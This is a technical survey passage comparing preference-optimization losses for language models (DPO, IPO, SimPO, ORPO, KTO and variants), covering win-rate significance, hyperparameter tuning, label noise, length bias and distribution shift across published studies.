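Spangher and colleagues used 200 prompts, Gorbatovski and colleagues used 500 for summaries, and AlpacaEval has 805. The last column is larger than the interval because both win rates have errors, which makes the standard error of the gap √2 times that of a single win rate.

These thresholds are sometimes too strict. The standard error shrinks as a win rate moves away from 50%, and at 91% with 500 prompts it is only 1.3 points. Two methods also usually answer the same prompts, and a prompt that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other, so part of the error cancels. If b is the share of the n prompts on which only method A beats the opponent, and c the share on which only method B does, the gap is b − c and its standard error is √((b + c − (b − c)²)/n). For two methods near 50% that get different verdicts on only 20% of AlpacaEval's prompts, the threshold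 falls from 4.9 points to 3.1. But this calculation needs the verdict on every prompt, and summary tables give only the totals.

The formula also doesn't account for randomness in training. Repeating a run with a different random seed produces a different model, and in Li's sweep of 20 losses, this variation was large enough that a 4-point lead could have been due to chance.

### Best runs and typical runs on safety data

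Ahrabian and colleagues compared DPO, SimPO and length-normalized DPO over a wide range of settings. They argue that DPO needs length normalization because the log-probability ratio between the model and its reference varies more for longer responses. Let ρ(y) be that ratio for a response y, log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], divided by the number of tokens in y. The loss is then

L_LN-DPO = −log σ(β · [ρ(y_w) − ρ(y_l)])

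This is close to SimPO. With a(y) for the model's average log-probability per token, as in SimPO's loss, and a_ref(y) for the same average under the reference model, the loss becomes

L_LN-DPO = −log σ(β · [a(y_w) − a(y_l)] − β · [a_ref(y_w) − a_ref(y_l)])

The last term replaces SimPO's constant γ. The target is therefore high when the reference model already ranks a pair as labeled, and low or even negative when it ranks the pair the other way. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that this makes the method less sensitive to wrong labels. By the same logic, the method would learn less from correct labels that contradict the reference model.

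They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on SafeRLHF, a human-labelled safety dataset, and tested it on prompts from HH-RLHF so that the test prompts came from a different source than the training data. They tried five values of β for DPO, six for length-normalized DPO, and 24 combinations of β and γ for SimPO. A small reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored the answers.

At their best, the three methods had similar win rates. DPO's answers beat the starting model's 60.7% of the time, length-normalized DPO's about 62.0% and SimPO's about 63.7%. SimPO's answers were 23% shorter than DPO's, and length-normalized DPO's were 16% shorter.

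Ahrabian and colleagues also compared the methods' answers directly, prompt by prompt. They did this once with each method's best run and once with the run at the 75th percentile, which beat three-quarters of that method's other runs. Counting ties as half a win, the win rates in percent are:

| Comparison | Best runs | 75th-percentile runs |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO against DPO | 51.8 | 55.0 |
| Length-normalized DPO against DPO | 50.2 | 53.0 |
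| SimPO against length-normalized DPO | 52.3 | 51.4 |

DPO's scores drop more than the other two methods' between the best runs and the 75th percentile. On best runs, the three nearly tie, with DPO level with length-normalized DPO and only slightly behind SimPO. At the 75th percentile, the order is the same, but DPO clearly trails both. The 75th percentile is still well above a typical result, and Ahrabian and colleagues also report that DPO had the lowest average over all settings and often scored below the starting model.

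The number of prompts isn't reported. Distinguishing a win rate of 51.8% from 50% would take about 3,000 prompts, while 55.0% would take only about 400. The gap at the 75th percentile is therefore much less likely to be due to chance than the gap between the best runs.

### ORPO with a separate SFT stage

For ORPO, the training pipeline matters even more than the settings. Gorbatovski and colleagues moved its supervised term into a separate SFT stage and then trained on the preference term alone, scaled by a β:

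L = −log σ(β · [log odds(y_w) − log odds(y_l)])

They compared this with the original form on Llama 3.1 8B, using UltraFeedback for both stages so that the extra stage added no new data. They searched for a good learning rate in each case. These are the win rates in percent:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original ORPO from the pretrained model | 14.8 | 8.4 |
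| Original ORPO from the SFT model | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| ORPO's preference term alone from the SFT model | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| DPO from the SFT model | 23.4 | 17.5 |

On AlpacaEval 2, ORPO scores 8.6 points below DPO or 0.7 above it, depending on the pipeline. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that adding an SFT stage improved ORPO only when they also removed the supervised term from the second stage. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that such a term lowers chat scores.

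They made the same two changes to Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning (ASFT), a relative of ORPO that scores each response separately. In runs that used UltraChat for the SFT stage, tuning β instead of leaving it at 1 then raised ORPO's AlpacaEval score by another 3.5 points and ASFT's by 8.3. On TL;DR summaries, tuning β raised ORPO's win rate by 7.0 points and ASFT's by 43.4, which narrowed ASFT's gap behind DPO from 47 points to 4.

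### The order on summaries and on UltraFeedback

For their main comparison, Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned eight methods: DPO, IPO, SimPO, ORPO, ASFT, Anchored Preference Optimization (APO-Zero), Noise Contrastive Alignment (NCA) and Calibrated DPO (Cal-DPO). They tried at least six values of β for each method and usually three or four learning rates. All their experiments together took about 651 GPU-days.

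The table shows each method's best run on TL;DR and UltraFeedback, with its rank in brackets. For TL;DR, GPT-4o compared the model's summaries with those in a 500-example validation set. For UltraFeedback, the score is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | TL;DR, Llama 3B | UltraFeedback, Llama 3B | UltraFeedback, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 91.2 (6) | 11.43 (1) | 26.82 (4) |
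| IPO | 91.4 (4) | 11.24 (2) | 28.18 (2) |
| SimPO | 91.6 (3) | 10.56 (6) | 27.65 (3) |
| ORPO | 90.2 (7) | 10.67 (3) | 28.25 (1) |
| APO-Zero | 92.6 (1) | 10.36 (7) | 23.15 (7) |
| NCA | 91.8 (2) | 10.33 (8) | 23.21 (5) |
| Cal-DPO | 91.4 (4) | 10.62 (5) | 23.19 (6) |
| ASFT | 87.2 (8) | 10.63 (4) | 20.82 (8) |
| SFT model | 35.6 | 5.02 | 10.27 |

With the same 3-billion-parameter model, the top two methods on TL;DR are the bottom two on UltraFeedback, and Kendall's tau between the two rankings is −0.54. Taken at face value, this would be one of the strongest signs that rankings on UltraFeedback don't carry over to other data.

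But the gaps are too small to support that reading. On TL;DR, seven of the eight methods are within 2.4 points of one another. With 500 prompts, a gap between two win rates at this level must be about 3.5 points to be significant if they are treated as independent. Only ASFT is clearly behind some of the others. A paired analysis might separate APO-Zero from ORPO if the two got different verdicts on only a few prompts, but theirs is the largest of the 21 gaps among the seven methods, so it is the most likely to look significant by chance. On UltraFeedback, the 3B model's scores span only 1.1 points, and each has a standard error of about half a point. None of the reversals between TL;DR and UltraFeedback therefore meets the strict rule for a real disagreement.

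The TL;DR results don't show that the order is stable, either. Almost every method wins more than 90% of comparisons, so a better loss could raise the win rate only slightly.

On UltraFeedback, Gorbatovski and colleagues' 8B model scores higher than Meng and colleagues' Llama-3-Base setup by 5.7 points with SimPO, 8.6 with DPO, 13.8 with IPO and 16.1 with ORPO. Better tuning can't explain all of the rise, because Gorbatovski and colleagues used a newer Llama and their SFT model already scored 4 points higher. They also changed ORPO's loss. But a better starting point alone would not easily explain why IPO gained more than twice as much as SimPO. Meng and colleagues' tuning was probably good enough for SimPO but not for IPO, so the large gaps in their table overstate SimPO's advantage.

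Picking the best run also affects this newer ranking. Gorbatovski and colleagues report the average of each method's three best settings for the 8B model:

| Method | Best run | Average of the best three |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 28.25 | 25.67 |
| IPO | 28.18 | 27.07 |
| SimPO | 27.65 | 26.99 |
| DPO | 26.82 | 26.16 |

ORPO goes from first to fourth, which brings Kendall's tau between the two columns down to 0. Its first place came from one unusually good run, and its three best scores have a standard deviation of 2.3 points. ORPO also had more chances to produce such a run, with 24 combinations of β and learning rate. SimPO had only seven, because Gorbatovski and colleagues tried a single learning rate for it on this model. If all settings were equally good and the scores differed only by a sampling error of 0.8 points, the best of 24 would still beat the best of seven by about half a point,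 and ORPO leads SimPO by 0.6. (Because all runs answer the same prompts, the true effect is probably smaller.)

The ranking also depends on the amount of supervised training. When the SFT model was trained on only 3% of UltraChat, DPO and IPO scored highest, and ASFT, which came last in the full comparison, scored higher than ORPO and SimPO. With 10%, all methods reached about 95% of their full performance.

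### Comparing two responses or scoring each alone

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that the choice between a pairwise and a pointwise loss matters much more than whether the score is a log-ratio to the reference model, as in DPO, or log odds, as in ORPO. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO have pairwise losses. The other four methods have pointwise losses, though Cal-DPO's also contains a pairwise term.

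There is good evidence that pairwise methods beat pointwise ones for the 8B model on UltraFeedback. The lowest pairwise score, 26.8, is 3.6 points above the highest pointwise score, a gap of about three standard errors. All four pairwise methods also beat all four pointwise ones on Arena-Hard, and again with Mistral-7B as the base model. For the 3B model, the two groups' averages on AlpacaEval 2 differ by only half a point.

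Gorbatovski and colleagues ran a permutation test on the split. Eight methods can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, and they counted how many of these divisions would produce a gap at least as large as the real one. On the 8B model, the real division had the largest gap on every benchmark, so p is 1/70, or 0.014. That is the smallest value the test can give, and it means only that the pairwise methods took the top four places. All four measures give this result, but they describe the same eight models, so they are not independent confirmations.

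Comparing losses that share a score and differ only in how they use it is a cleaner test. ORPO and ASFT form one such couple. On mathematics data, Gorbatovski and colleagues built two more, with scores from a method called AlphaPO and from a version of DPO that uses the forward KL divergence. They trained Qwen 2.5 models on about 53,000 pairs from Yuan and colleagues' collection of reasoning data. These are the average accuracies on six mathematics tests, in percent:

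| Score | 7B, pairwise | 7B, pointwise | 14B, pairwise | 14B, pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log odds (ORPO and ASFT) | 29.7 | 29.0 | 32.8 | 30.8 |
| AlphaPO | 29.5 | 29.2 | 31.6 | 29.2 |
| Forward KL | 26.7 | 26.4 | 28.4 | 27.5 |

The pairwise loss beats the pointwise loss in all six comparisons, by less than a point at 7 billion parameters and by 0.9 to 2.4 points at 14 billion. But among the pairwise losses at 14 billion, using log odds as the score instead of forward KL adds 4.4 points, more than any gap between a pairwise loss and its pointwise counterpart. The claim that the score is secondary therefore holds for the log-ratio and log odds, which most DPO variants use, but not for every score.

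Pairwise losses can also differ from one another. On Mistral-7B, SimPO wins 22.3% of comparisons on Arena-Hard and IPO wins 15.9%, and their 95% intervals do not overlap. The order reverses on AlpacaEval 2, where the same model scores 24.5 with IPO and 23.1 with SimPO.

The study did not include KTO, but APO-Zero is a close substitute. KTO's loss differs from APO-Zero's only by a constant when KTO uses its default weights and its reference point z₀ is fixed at 0. APO-Zero scored 3.7 points below DPO on the 8B model, which is consistent with KTO usually ranking below DPO on chat benchmarks. On summaries, however, APO-Zero ranked slightly above DPO, while Spangher and colleagues found KTO well below it.

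After tuning, SimPO averaged about a point lower on mathematics than the other three pairwise methods at both model sizes. DPO, ORPO and IPO averaged between 29.7 and 30.2 at 7 billion parameters and between 32.3 and 32.8 at 14 billion. SimPO's best β was 20, the highest value in the search, so a higher one might have done better. Li's SimPO runs on Qwen models and GSM8K used a β of 0.1, 200 times lower.

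### Prompt bias and task difficulty

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the advantage of pairwise losses to what they call prompt-specific bias, which is the average score a model gives the responses to a prompt. A model may give high scores to all responses to one prompt and low scores to all responses to another, but this bias doesn't affect which response to a prompt ranks higher.

This bias doesn't affect a pairwise loss, which depends only on the difference between the two scores. For example, with β set to 1, a chosen response might score 3 and a rejected one 1, which is already the right order. Lowering both scores by 2, to 1 and −1, keeps the difference at 2, so the DPO loss stays at 0.13. ASFT's loss is −log σ(r_w) − log σ(−r_l), where r_w and r_l are the chosen and rejected scores, and it falls from 1.36 to 0.63. ASFT therefore rewards the model for a shift that doesn't improve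 the ranking.

The general argument is based on the sum of the derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores of all responses to a prompt. This sum is always zero in a pairwise loss, because each pair contributes two derivatives of equal size and opposite sign, but it is zero only by coincidence in a pointwise loss. Pointwise training therefore uses some of the model's capacity to remove the bias, leaving less for pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

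On this account, the gap between the two kinds of loss should be largest when the task is moderately difficult for the model. If the task is easy, the model has enough capacity to both remove the bias and rank the pairs, so both losses do well. If it is very hard, the model can do little of either, so both losses do about equally badly. Gorbatovski and colleagues place TL;DR with the 3B model at the easy end, UltraFeedback with the same model at the hard end, and UltraFeedback with the 8B and Mistral models in the middle.

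They tested the idea on tiny networks with one to eight hidden units, trained on artificial pairs and averaged over 1,000 random seeds. Without bias in the data, networks trained with any of the losses were equally accurate. With bias, the methods' results largely overlapped at one hidden unit, the pairwise losses gave higher accuracy at three, and the difference disappeared above four. In the real models with 8 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback, scores varied more between prompts after pairwise training than after pointwise training, as the account predicts. Results for the 3B model were mixed.

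The toy experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but not that it caused the gap in the language models. The weak point is that Gorbatovski and colleagues did not define difficulty in advance, and a missing gap can be explained by a task being either too easy or too hard. On mathematics, the two groups separate clearly only at 14B parameters, so the explanation holds only if the task was hard for the 7B model. A simpler explanation for TL;DR is that the scores were near their ceiling. A better test would be to measure difficulty before training, for example by how many pairs the SFT model already ranks correctly, and then predict where the gap will appear.

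If the account is right, changing the dataset can make the gap between pairwise and pointwise losses appear or vanish because the new task is easier or harder. The account would not explain a change in the ranking of DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, which are all pairwise.

### Is a method that is easier to tune better?

Some of the seemingly unfair advantages in these comparisons may be real. Ahrabian and colleagues argue that most developers lack the resources for a wide search, so they should care about the result they can expect from a few runs rather than the best possible result. By that standard, the paper recommends starting with SimPO, with a β of 1.0 or 1.5 and γ around 1.2. SimPO also took almost half as long to train as DPO because it needs no reference model, so the same budget allows nearly twice as many runs.

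The argument is sound, but how easy a method seems to tune depends on which settings the researchers try. In Ahrabian and colleagues' search, the highest β for DPO was 50 times the lowest, while the highest for SimPO was only 2.5 times the lowest. A wider range will usually include more bad runs. They also found that DPO did better at low β, so its runs at β = 0.3 and 0.5 probably lowered its typical score. Gorbatovski and colleagues used lower values for DPO, from 0.001 to 0.1, and a much wider range for SimPO, from 0.05 to 5 on Llama models. They reached the opposite conclusion about stability, that methods with a reference model, like DPO, were generally less prone to losing quality than those without one.

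It also matters whether good settings carry over to new data, because a developer can then copy them instead of searching. These are the values of β that gave Gorbatovski and colleagues their best results:

| Method | TL;DR, Llama 3B | UltraFeedback, Llama 3B | UltraFeedback, Llama 8B | UltraFeedback, Mistral 7B | Mathematics, Qwen 7B | Mathematics, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
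| IPO | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| SimPO | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| ORPO | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

On summaries and chat, SimPO's best β varies by a factor of 4 and DPO's by a factor of 17, so SimPO has some advantage for a developer who copies published settings. The best values alone don't show how much a slightly wrong β would hurt performance. SimPO loses this advantage on mathematics, where its best β is at least 10 times higher than on the other data and ORPO's is at least 40 times lower. A developer who moved from chat data to mathematics with either method would have to search for β again.

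## Why might a dataset favour one loss over another?

At least five properties of a preference dataset could change which loss does best: the share of wrong labels, the length difference between the two responses, how far the responses are from what the model would write itself, the balance of good and bad labels, and the quality of the chosen responses. The loss formulas give reason to expect each property to have an effect, but few experiments have varied one of them while comparing losses. The most direct experiments varied label noise and found no consistent change in the ranking of DPO and IPO.

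### Label noise

Suppose that one response in each pair really is better, but a share p of the labels name the other one. With unlimited data and training, DPO matches the model's implied probability, σ(βm), to the share of correct labels, 1 − p. IPO has a target of 1/(2τ) for correct labels and −1/(2τ) for flipped ones, and it settles at their weighted average. The ideal margins are therefore

DPO: m = (1/β) · ln((1 − p)/p)

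IPO: m = (1 − 2p)/(2τ)

With β = τ = 0.1, they take these values:

| Share of labels flipped | DPO's ideal margin | IPO's ideal margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite | 5 |
| 0.1 | About 22 | 4 |
| 0.25 | About 11 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Label noise lowers the target margin for both DPO and IPO, but neither loss ranks the responses in the wrong order until more than half of the labels are wrong. The two losses differ most when the labels are clean, because only IPO then has a finite target. Even a few contradictory labels would give DPO a finite target too.

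Most datasets have only one label per pair, however, so DPO's finite margins in the table apply only if the model averages over the labels of similar pairs. A large model trained for a long time on a small dataset can memorize each label instead. DPO then pushes the margin towards infinity for correctly labelled pairs and towards minus infinity for flipped ones, while IPO stops at 5 and −5.

This part of the argument has some experimental support. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) trained models on 86,000 pairs from a number puzzle, labelled by a known reward function. DPO needed a large β to stay stable and avoid overfitting, while IPO worked over a wider range of settings. Neither method helped on puzzles unlike those in training.

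*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes IPO as more robust to noise because a mislabelled pair has bounded influence. This is true of the final margin but not of the gradient during training. Suppose correct pairs have already taught the model a margin of 5 in the right direction. A similar but flipped pair is then 10 away from its IPO target, twice as far as at the start, so its gradient is twice as large. In DPO, the flipped pair's weight rises only from 0.50 to 0.62 and can never exceed 1. The formulas alone therefore don't show which loss is more robust to noise.

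Real training also stops long before any margin becomes infinite. If gradient descent could adjust one pair's margin directly in small steps, DPO would need about nine times as many steps to reach a margin of 22 as to reach 5, and about 15 times as many to reach 50 as to reach 22. Early in training, noise affects the losses in almost the same way. Near a margin of zero, the gradient with respect to the margin is about the same size for every pair, and flipping a pair's label reverses its direction. Flipping a share p of the labels therefore multiplies the average gradient by 1 − 2p for both DPO and IPO.

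Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, proved a related result for DPO, IPO and SLiC, which stops increasing the margin once it reaches a threshold. The proof uses a simplified model with one-token answers and a limited number of training steps. The model's error on new pairs stays near zero for noise rates p up to almost one half, if there are enough examples and the model's internal representations separate the two kinds of example well. When separation is poor, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2p)². Compared with clean labels, that is 4 times as many at p = 0.25 and 25 times as many at p = 0.4.

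They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two of Anthropic's sets of test statements, flipping between 0 and 50% of the labels. With all three losses, accuracy held up with more labels flipped on the set that the model separated better. The effect of noise may therefore depend on the dataset and the model, without changing the order of the losses much.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, ran the most direct test of DPO against IPO. They flipped 0, 20% or 40% of the labels in three datasets and trained two models on each. GPT-4 then compared the answers with those of an older OpenAI model or, for TL;DR, with the dataset's chosen summaries. Each cell gives DPO's win rate and then IPO's, in percent:

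| Model and dataset | No added noise | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 90.6 / 88.5 | 86.2 / 87.3 | 82.7 / 82.9 |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca Comparison | 69.8 / 68.7 | 68.3 / 64.6 | 65.8 / 61.7 |
| Mistral-7B, TL;DR | 63.0 / 62.0 | 56.8 / 57.0 | 49.6 / 45.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | 60.5 / 59.8 | 56.2 / 55.4 | 54.0 / 50.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca Comparison | 51.1 / 51.8 | 46.1 / 50.6 | 44.7 / 49.6 |
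| Llama-2-7B, TL;DR | 56.8 / 54.2 | 42.4 / 50.8 | 35.2 / 51.6 |

DPO leads in five of the six rows without added noise. IPO leads in four rows with 20% of labels flipped and in three with 40%. Going from no added noise to 40% moves the gap in IPO's favor in three rows and in DPO's favor in the other three. The one gap that is clearly too large for chance is IPO's 16.4-point lead on TL;DR with Llama-2. On the same data with Mistral, DPO is ahead by 4.4 points. The base model therefore seems to decide which loss suffers more from noise. (The 90.6 for DPO is the published score of the Zephyr model, so that cell does not compare two runs by the same researchers.)

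The same study supports the memorization argument. With 20% of TL;DR labels flipped, Mistral's win rate after DPO fell from 56.8% after one pass over the data to 48.6% after three. When no labels were flipped, Llama-2's win rate rose from 49.0% after one pass to 53.6% after two.

Judging by KTO's formula, it should resist noisy labels better than DPO. With x = β(s − z₀), the weight of a response labelled good is proportional to σ(x) · σ(−x), which peaks at x = 0 and shrinks in both directions. KTO therefore gives little weight to a label that is strongly at odds with the model, while DPO gives it almost full weight. But with β = 0.1, s must be 50 below z₀ before the weight nearly vanishes. At 5 below, the product is still 0.235, compared with a maximum of 0.25, so brief training would show little benefit.

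KTO improved far less than DPO or IPO when Meng and colleagues replaced the labels in their Llama-3-Instruct data with better ones. This is consistent with KTO depending less on label quality, although one relabelling with one model is weak evidence.

SimPO and ORPO have been tested even less with noisy labels. In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, SimPO's average score on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard fell from 24.9 to 23.1 as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 20%, but the paper compared SimPO only with modified versions of itself. A toy experiment in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) compared DPO, ORPO and SimPO at 0% and 50% noise. The order changed, but labels carry no information when half of them are flipped, so accuracies between 0.53 and 0.59 are weak evidence about the losses.

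Losses designed for noise can rank differently on different datasets. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) trained several of them with one fixed recipe and measured their win rates against DPO trained on the same data. On UltraFeedback, ROPO, a method from Liang and colleagues, averaged 59.6%, while rDPO scored no more than 50.2%. Over all four datasets, rDPO averaged 55.5% and ROPO 46.7%, which implies that on the other three, ROPO averaged about 39% and rDPO at least 58%. A developer who chose between the two using only UltraFeedback would have picked the one that did worse on the other datasets. Noise isn't necessarily the cause, because the fixed settings may suit some datasets badly.

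Nobody knows UltraFeedback's true error rate. Two general-purpose reward models disagreed with about a quarter of the labels in a sample, but some of that disagreement must come from pairs of responses that are nearly equal in quality. If the error rate is substantial, the formulas predict that IPO will do better relative to DPO on small datasets with clean labels, such as checkable mathematics answers, than it does on UltraFeedback. The two GSM8K studies don't settle this, because IPO beat DPO in one and lost to it in the other.

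### Length gaps

Take a pair with a chosen response of 300 tokens, at an average log-probability of −1.0 per token, and a rejected response of 150 tokens, at −1.2. Per token, the model already favors the chosen response, but its total is lower because it is longer:

| | Chosen | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | −300 | −180 | −120 |
| Average per token | −1.0 | −1.2 | +0.2 |

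A loss that compared total log-probabilities would treat this pair as badly misranked. If only the chosen response changed, its average would have to rise to −0.6 to close the gap, making each token about 1.5 times as probable. If the chosen response were the shorter one, the total would favor it from the start, and training would do little to improve it. SimPO avoids both problems by comparing averages.

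DPO avoids the initial problem in another way. Its reference model assigns the same totals, −300 and −180, at the start, so the −120 difference cancels and the margin is zero. But length still affects later changes. If training raises every token's log-probability by 0.01 in both responses, the chosen total rises by 3 and the rejected total by 1.5. The margin grows by 1.5 although the model has learned nothing about which response is better. With length-normalized DPO, the same change leaves the margin at zero.

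Meng and colleagues removed length normalization from SimPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5 to 11.9 for Mistral-Base and from 32.1 to 19.1 for Mistral-Instruct, below DPO in both cases. Without normalization, the model produced long, repetitive text. On UltraFeedback pairs where the chosen response was shorter, it gave the rejected response the higher score.

They also measured the rank correlation between a response's length and the average log-probability the trained model gave it. The correlation was 0.82 for SimPO without normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. DPO's reference model therefore removes part of the length effect, as the example suggests. But DPO's answers were no longer than SimPO's, so this correlation doesn't directly predict how much a model writes.

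UltraFeedback contains pairs with length gaps in both directions, and because GPT-4 labelled it, its labels probably reflect some preference for longer answers. SimPO's advantage over DPO should shrink on pairs of equal length, where SimPO's division by length only rescales β. The GSM8K steps with corrupted digits would have been a good test of this, but Lahlou and colleagues did not run SimPO. Meng and colleagues changed the loss and kept the data fixed. The missing experiment is to train DPO and SimPO on two versions of one dataset, one with matched lengths and one with large gaps.

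Response length may matter too, because DPO and IPO calculate their margins from log-probabilities summed over each response. If the rejected response's log-probability doesn't change, an IPO target of 5 requires an average log-probability change of 0.017 per token in a 300-token chosen response, but 0.5 in a 10-token one. The same τ therefore restrains a model much more on long answers. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' runs with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the best constants for DPO and IPO were one-fifth as large on UltraFeedback as on TL;DR's short summaries, while SimPO's differed by a factor of two. Length could explain that, but so could other differences between the two tasks.

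### Responses unlike the model's own

DPO learns only from the responses in its dataset, so its loss doesn't register what happens to any others. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, show the danger with three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third a probability of 0. The dataset has one pair, which prefers the first answer to the second. If a and b are their probabilities after training, the DPO loss is

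L = log(1 + (b/a)^β)

The loss reaches its minimum whenever b is 0, whatever a is. A model that gives the first answer a probability of 0.1 and the third 0.9 therefore minimises the DPO loss, even though the data contains no preference for the third answer. PPO cannot reach this solution because its KL penalty covers everything the model writes and becomes infinite when the model gives an answer that the reference model never gives.

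The same gap exists in some of the variants. With τ = 0.1, IPO only requires a to be about 148 times b. Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.0007 satisfy this and leave almost 0.9 for the third answer. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes more generally that IPO controls the ratio between the two responses but not how far each drifts from the reference. SimPO's loss also depends only on a difference between the two responses. ORPO's supervised term rises as the chosen answer loses probability, and so does KTO's loss for good responses. So, at least in this toy case, poor coverage should hurt DPO, IPO and SimPO more than KTO and ORPO.

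Xu and colleagues proved that any solution PPO can find with a reward model learned from the data also minimizes the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot find some solutions that minimize the DPO loss. In a simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23 even though that response was not in the data.

They then used Llama-2-7B and a real safety dataset, SafeRLHF, to test the effect of distance between the model and the data. The first SFT model was trained on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset whose responses differ from SafeRLHF's. They brought the model closer to the data by fine-tuning it further on SafeRLHF's safe responses, or brought the data closer to the model by generating new responses and labelling them with a reward model. They measured helpfulness as a reward-model score relative to Beaver, a published model.

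| Training | Safe responses (%) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca SFT model | 41.6 | −2.62 |
| DPO from that model | 55.4 | −4.19 |
| DPO after extra SFT | 71.8 | −1.62 |
| DPO after extra SFT, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8 | 2.46 |
| DPO after extra SFT, without pairs of two unsafe or two safe responses | 95.8 | −2.86 |
| DPO on new responses, one round | 86.7 | −3.22 |
| DPO on new responses, four rounds | 99.9 | −2.96 |
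| PPO from the Alpaca SFT model | 99.5 | 1.69 |
| PPO after extra SFT | 99.6 | 4.47 |

The extra fine-tuning raised DPO's safety rate by 16.4 points and PPO's by 0.1, so the gap between the algorithms depended heavily on the starting model. But PPO had no room to improve on safety, and the extra fine-tuning also taught safe answers directly, which may account for some of DPO's gain. Dropping pairs helped as much as reducing the distance did.

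Fresh responses did not make DPO effective on competitive programming problems. DPO on the dataset's own correct and incorrect programs reduced a 34-billion-parameter model's success rate from 15.2% to 0%. With repeated rounds of DPO on the model's own programs, the rate was only 3.2%, compared with 22.4% for PPO.

Xu and colleagues did not test IPO, KTO, ORPO or SimPO. The nearest evidence for those methods comes from comparing Meng and colleagues' Base setups with their Instruct setups, where each model trained on its own responses. If distance hurts DPO more than KTO and ORPO, DPO should do relatively better in the Instruct setups. Its leads on AlpacaEval 2 changed in that direction:

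| DPO's lead | Mistral, Base to Instruct | Llama-3, Base to Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Over KTO | 2.0 to 2.3 | 4.0 to 7.2 |
| Over ORPO | 0.4 to 2.3 | 6.0 to 11.8 |

On Arena-Hard, however, DPO with Mistral went from leading both methods to trailing both. The starting models also differed, so the prediction remains a conjecture for language models.

IPO's ideal model also depends on who wrote the responses. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) derives this model from the reference model by multiplying each answer's probability by exp(w/τ) and renormalising, where w is the answer's average win rate against the responses in the data. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) also builds its analysis of IPO on this dependence. Suppose two answers beat weak opponents 95% and 90% of the time. With τ = 0.1, IPO multiplies the odds of the better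 answer over the other by e^0.5, or about 1.6. Against opponents of similar strength, the same two answers might win 59% and 41% of the time, and the factor becomes e^1.8, or about 6. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the data cover all the answers, DPO's ideal model is the same in both cases.

When a model's own responses replaced those from UltraFeedback's pool of 17 models, DPO's lead over IPO on AlpacaEval 2 grew from 3.3 to 6.5 points with Mistral and from 3.8 to 4.7 with Llama-3. IPO might have been expected to gain instead, because the pool includes weak models. Tuning τ separately for each setup can offset much of the effect of changing the responses.

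### Limited models and limited data

DPO and reinforcement learning can also differ when the responses do come from the reference model. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) analyse that case in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. With unlimited data and models flexible enough to represent both the true reward and the best policy, the two methods perform equally well. If only the language model is too limited, reinforcement learning does at least as well as DPO, because it can learn the reward correctly and then find the best policy available. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well because it doesn't depend on one. When both are limited, either method can do better.

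They argue that when data is finite, DPO has a harder problem than reward modelling. A reward model only has to score the finished response, while a DPO model has to spread that score over individual tokens, and the right value for an early token depends on how the reference model would continue. So even when the reward depends on a few features, DPO's target can depend on many.

The proof covers a task with two-token answers, where the reward for the first token depends on k of d features. With n preference pairs, DPO's error is at least proportional to d/n, while a reward model's can fall to about k · log(d)/n. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, the reward model needs about a third as much data, ignoring constants. That guarantee uses an estimator restricted to k features, which generally takes a lot of computation. The error bound for the more efficient alternative shrinks only as 1/√n. In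 the large samples where the lower limit for DPO applies, that bound is too loose to prove an advantage.

Results from small experiments go in the direction the theory predicts. Shi and colleagues used GPT-2-large and 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, with three random seeds. As the data shrank, a separately trained reward model predicted preferences better than the reward implied by DPO. Reinforcement learning beat online DPO when they froze half of the language model's layers, but lost to it when they restricted the reward model.

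UltraFeedback has 61,000 pairs, many more than these experiments used. The theory predicts that smaller datasets favour PPO over DPO when the true reward is simple. It makes no prediction about the ranking of DPO, IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO, all of which train the language model directly.

### Unpaired and unbalanced labels

KTO's clearest advantage is that it can use data the other four losses cannot. Suppose a service collects two responses to each prompt, and each response independently has a 90% chance of being approved by users. Only 18% of prompts will have one approved and one rejected response, and DPO can form pairs only from those. KTO can use every response, and setting λ_U to nine times λ_D gives approvals and rejections equal total weight.

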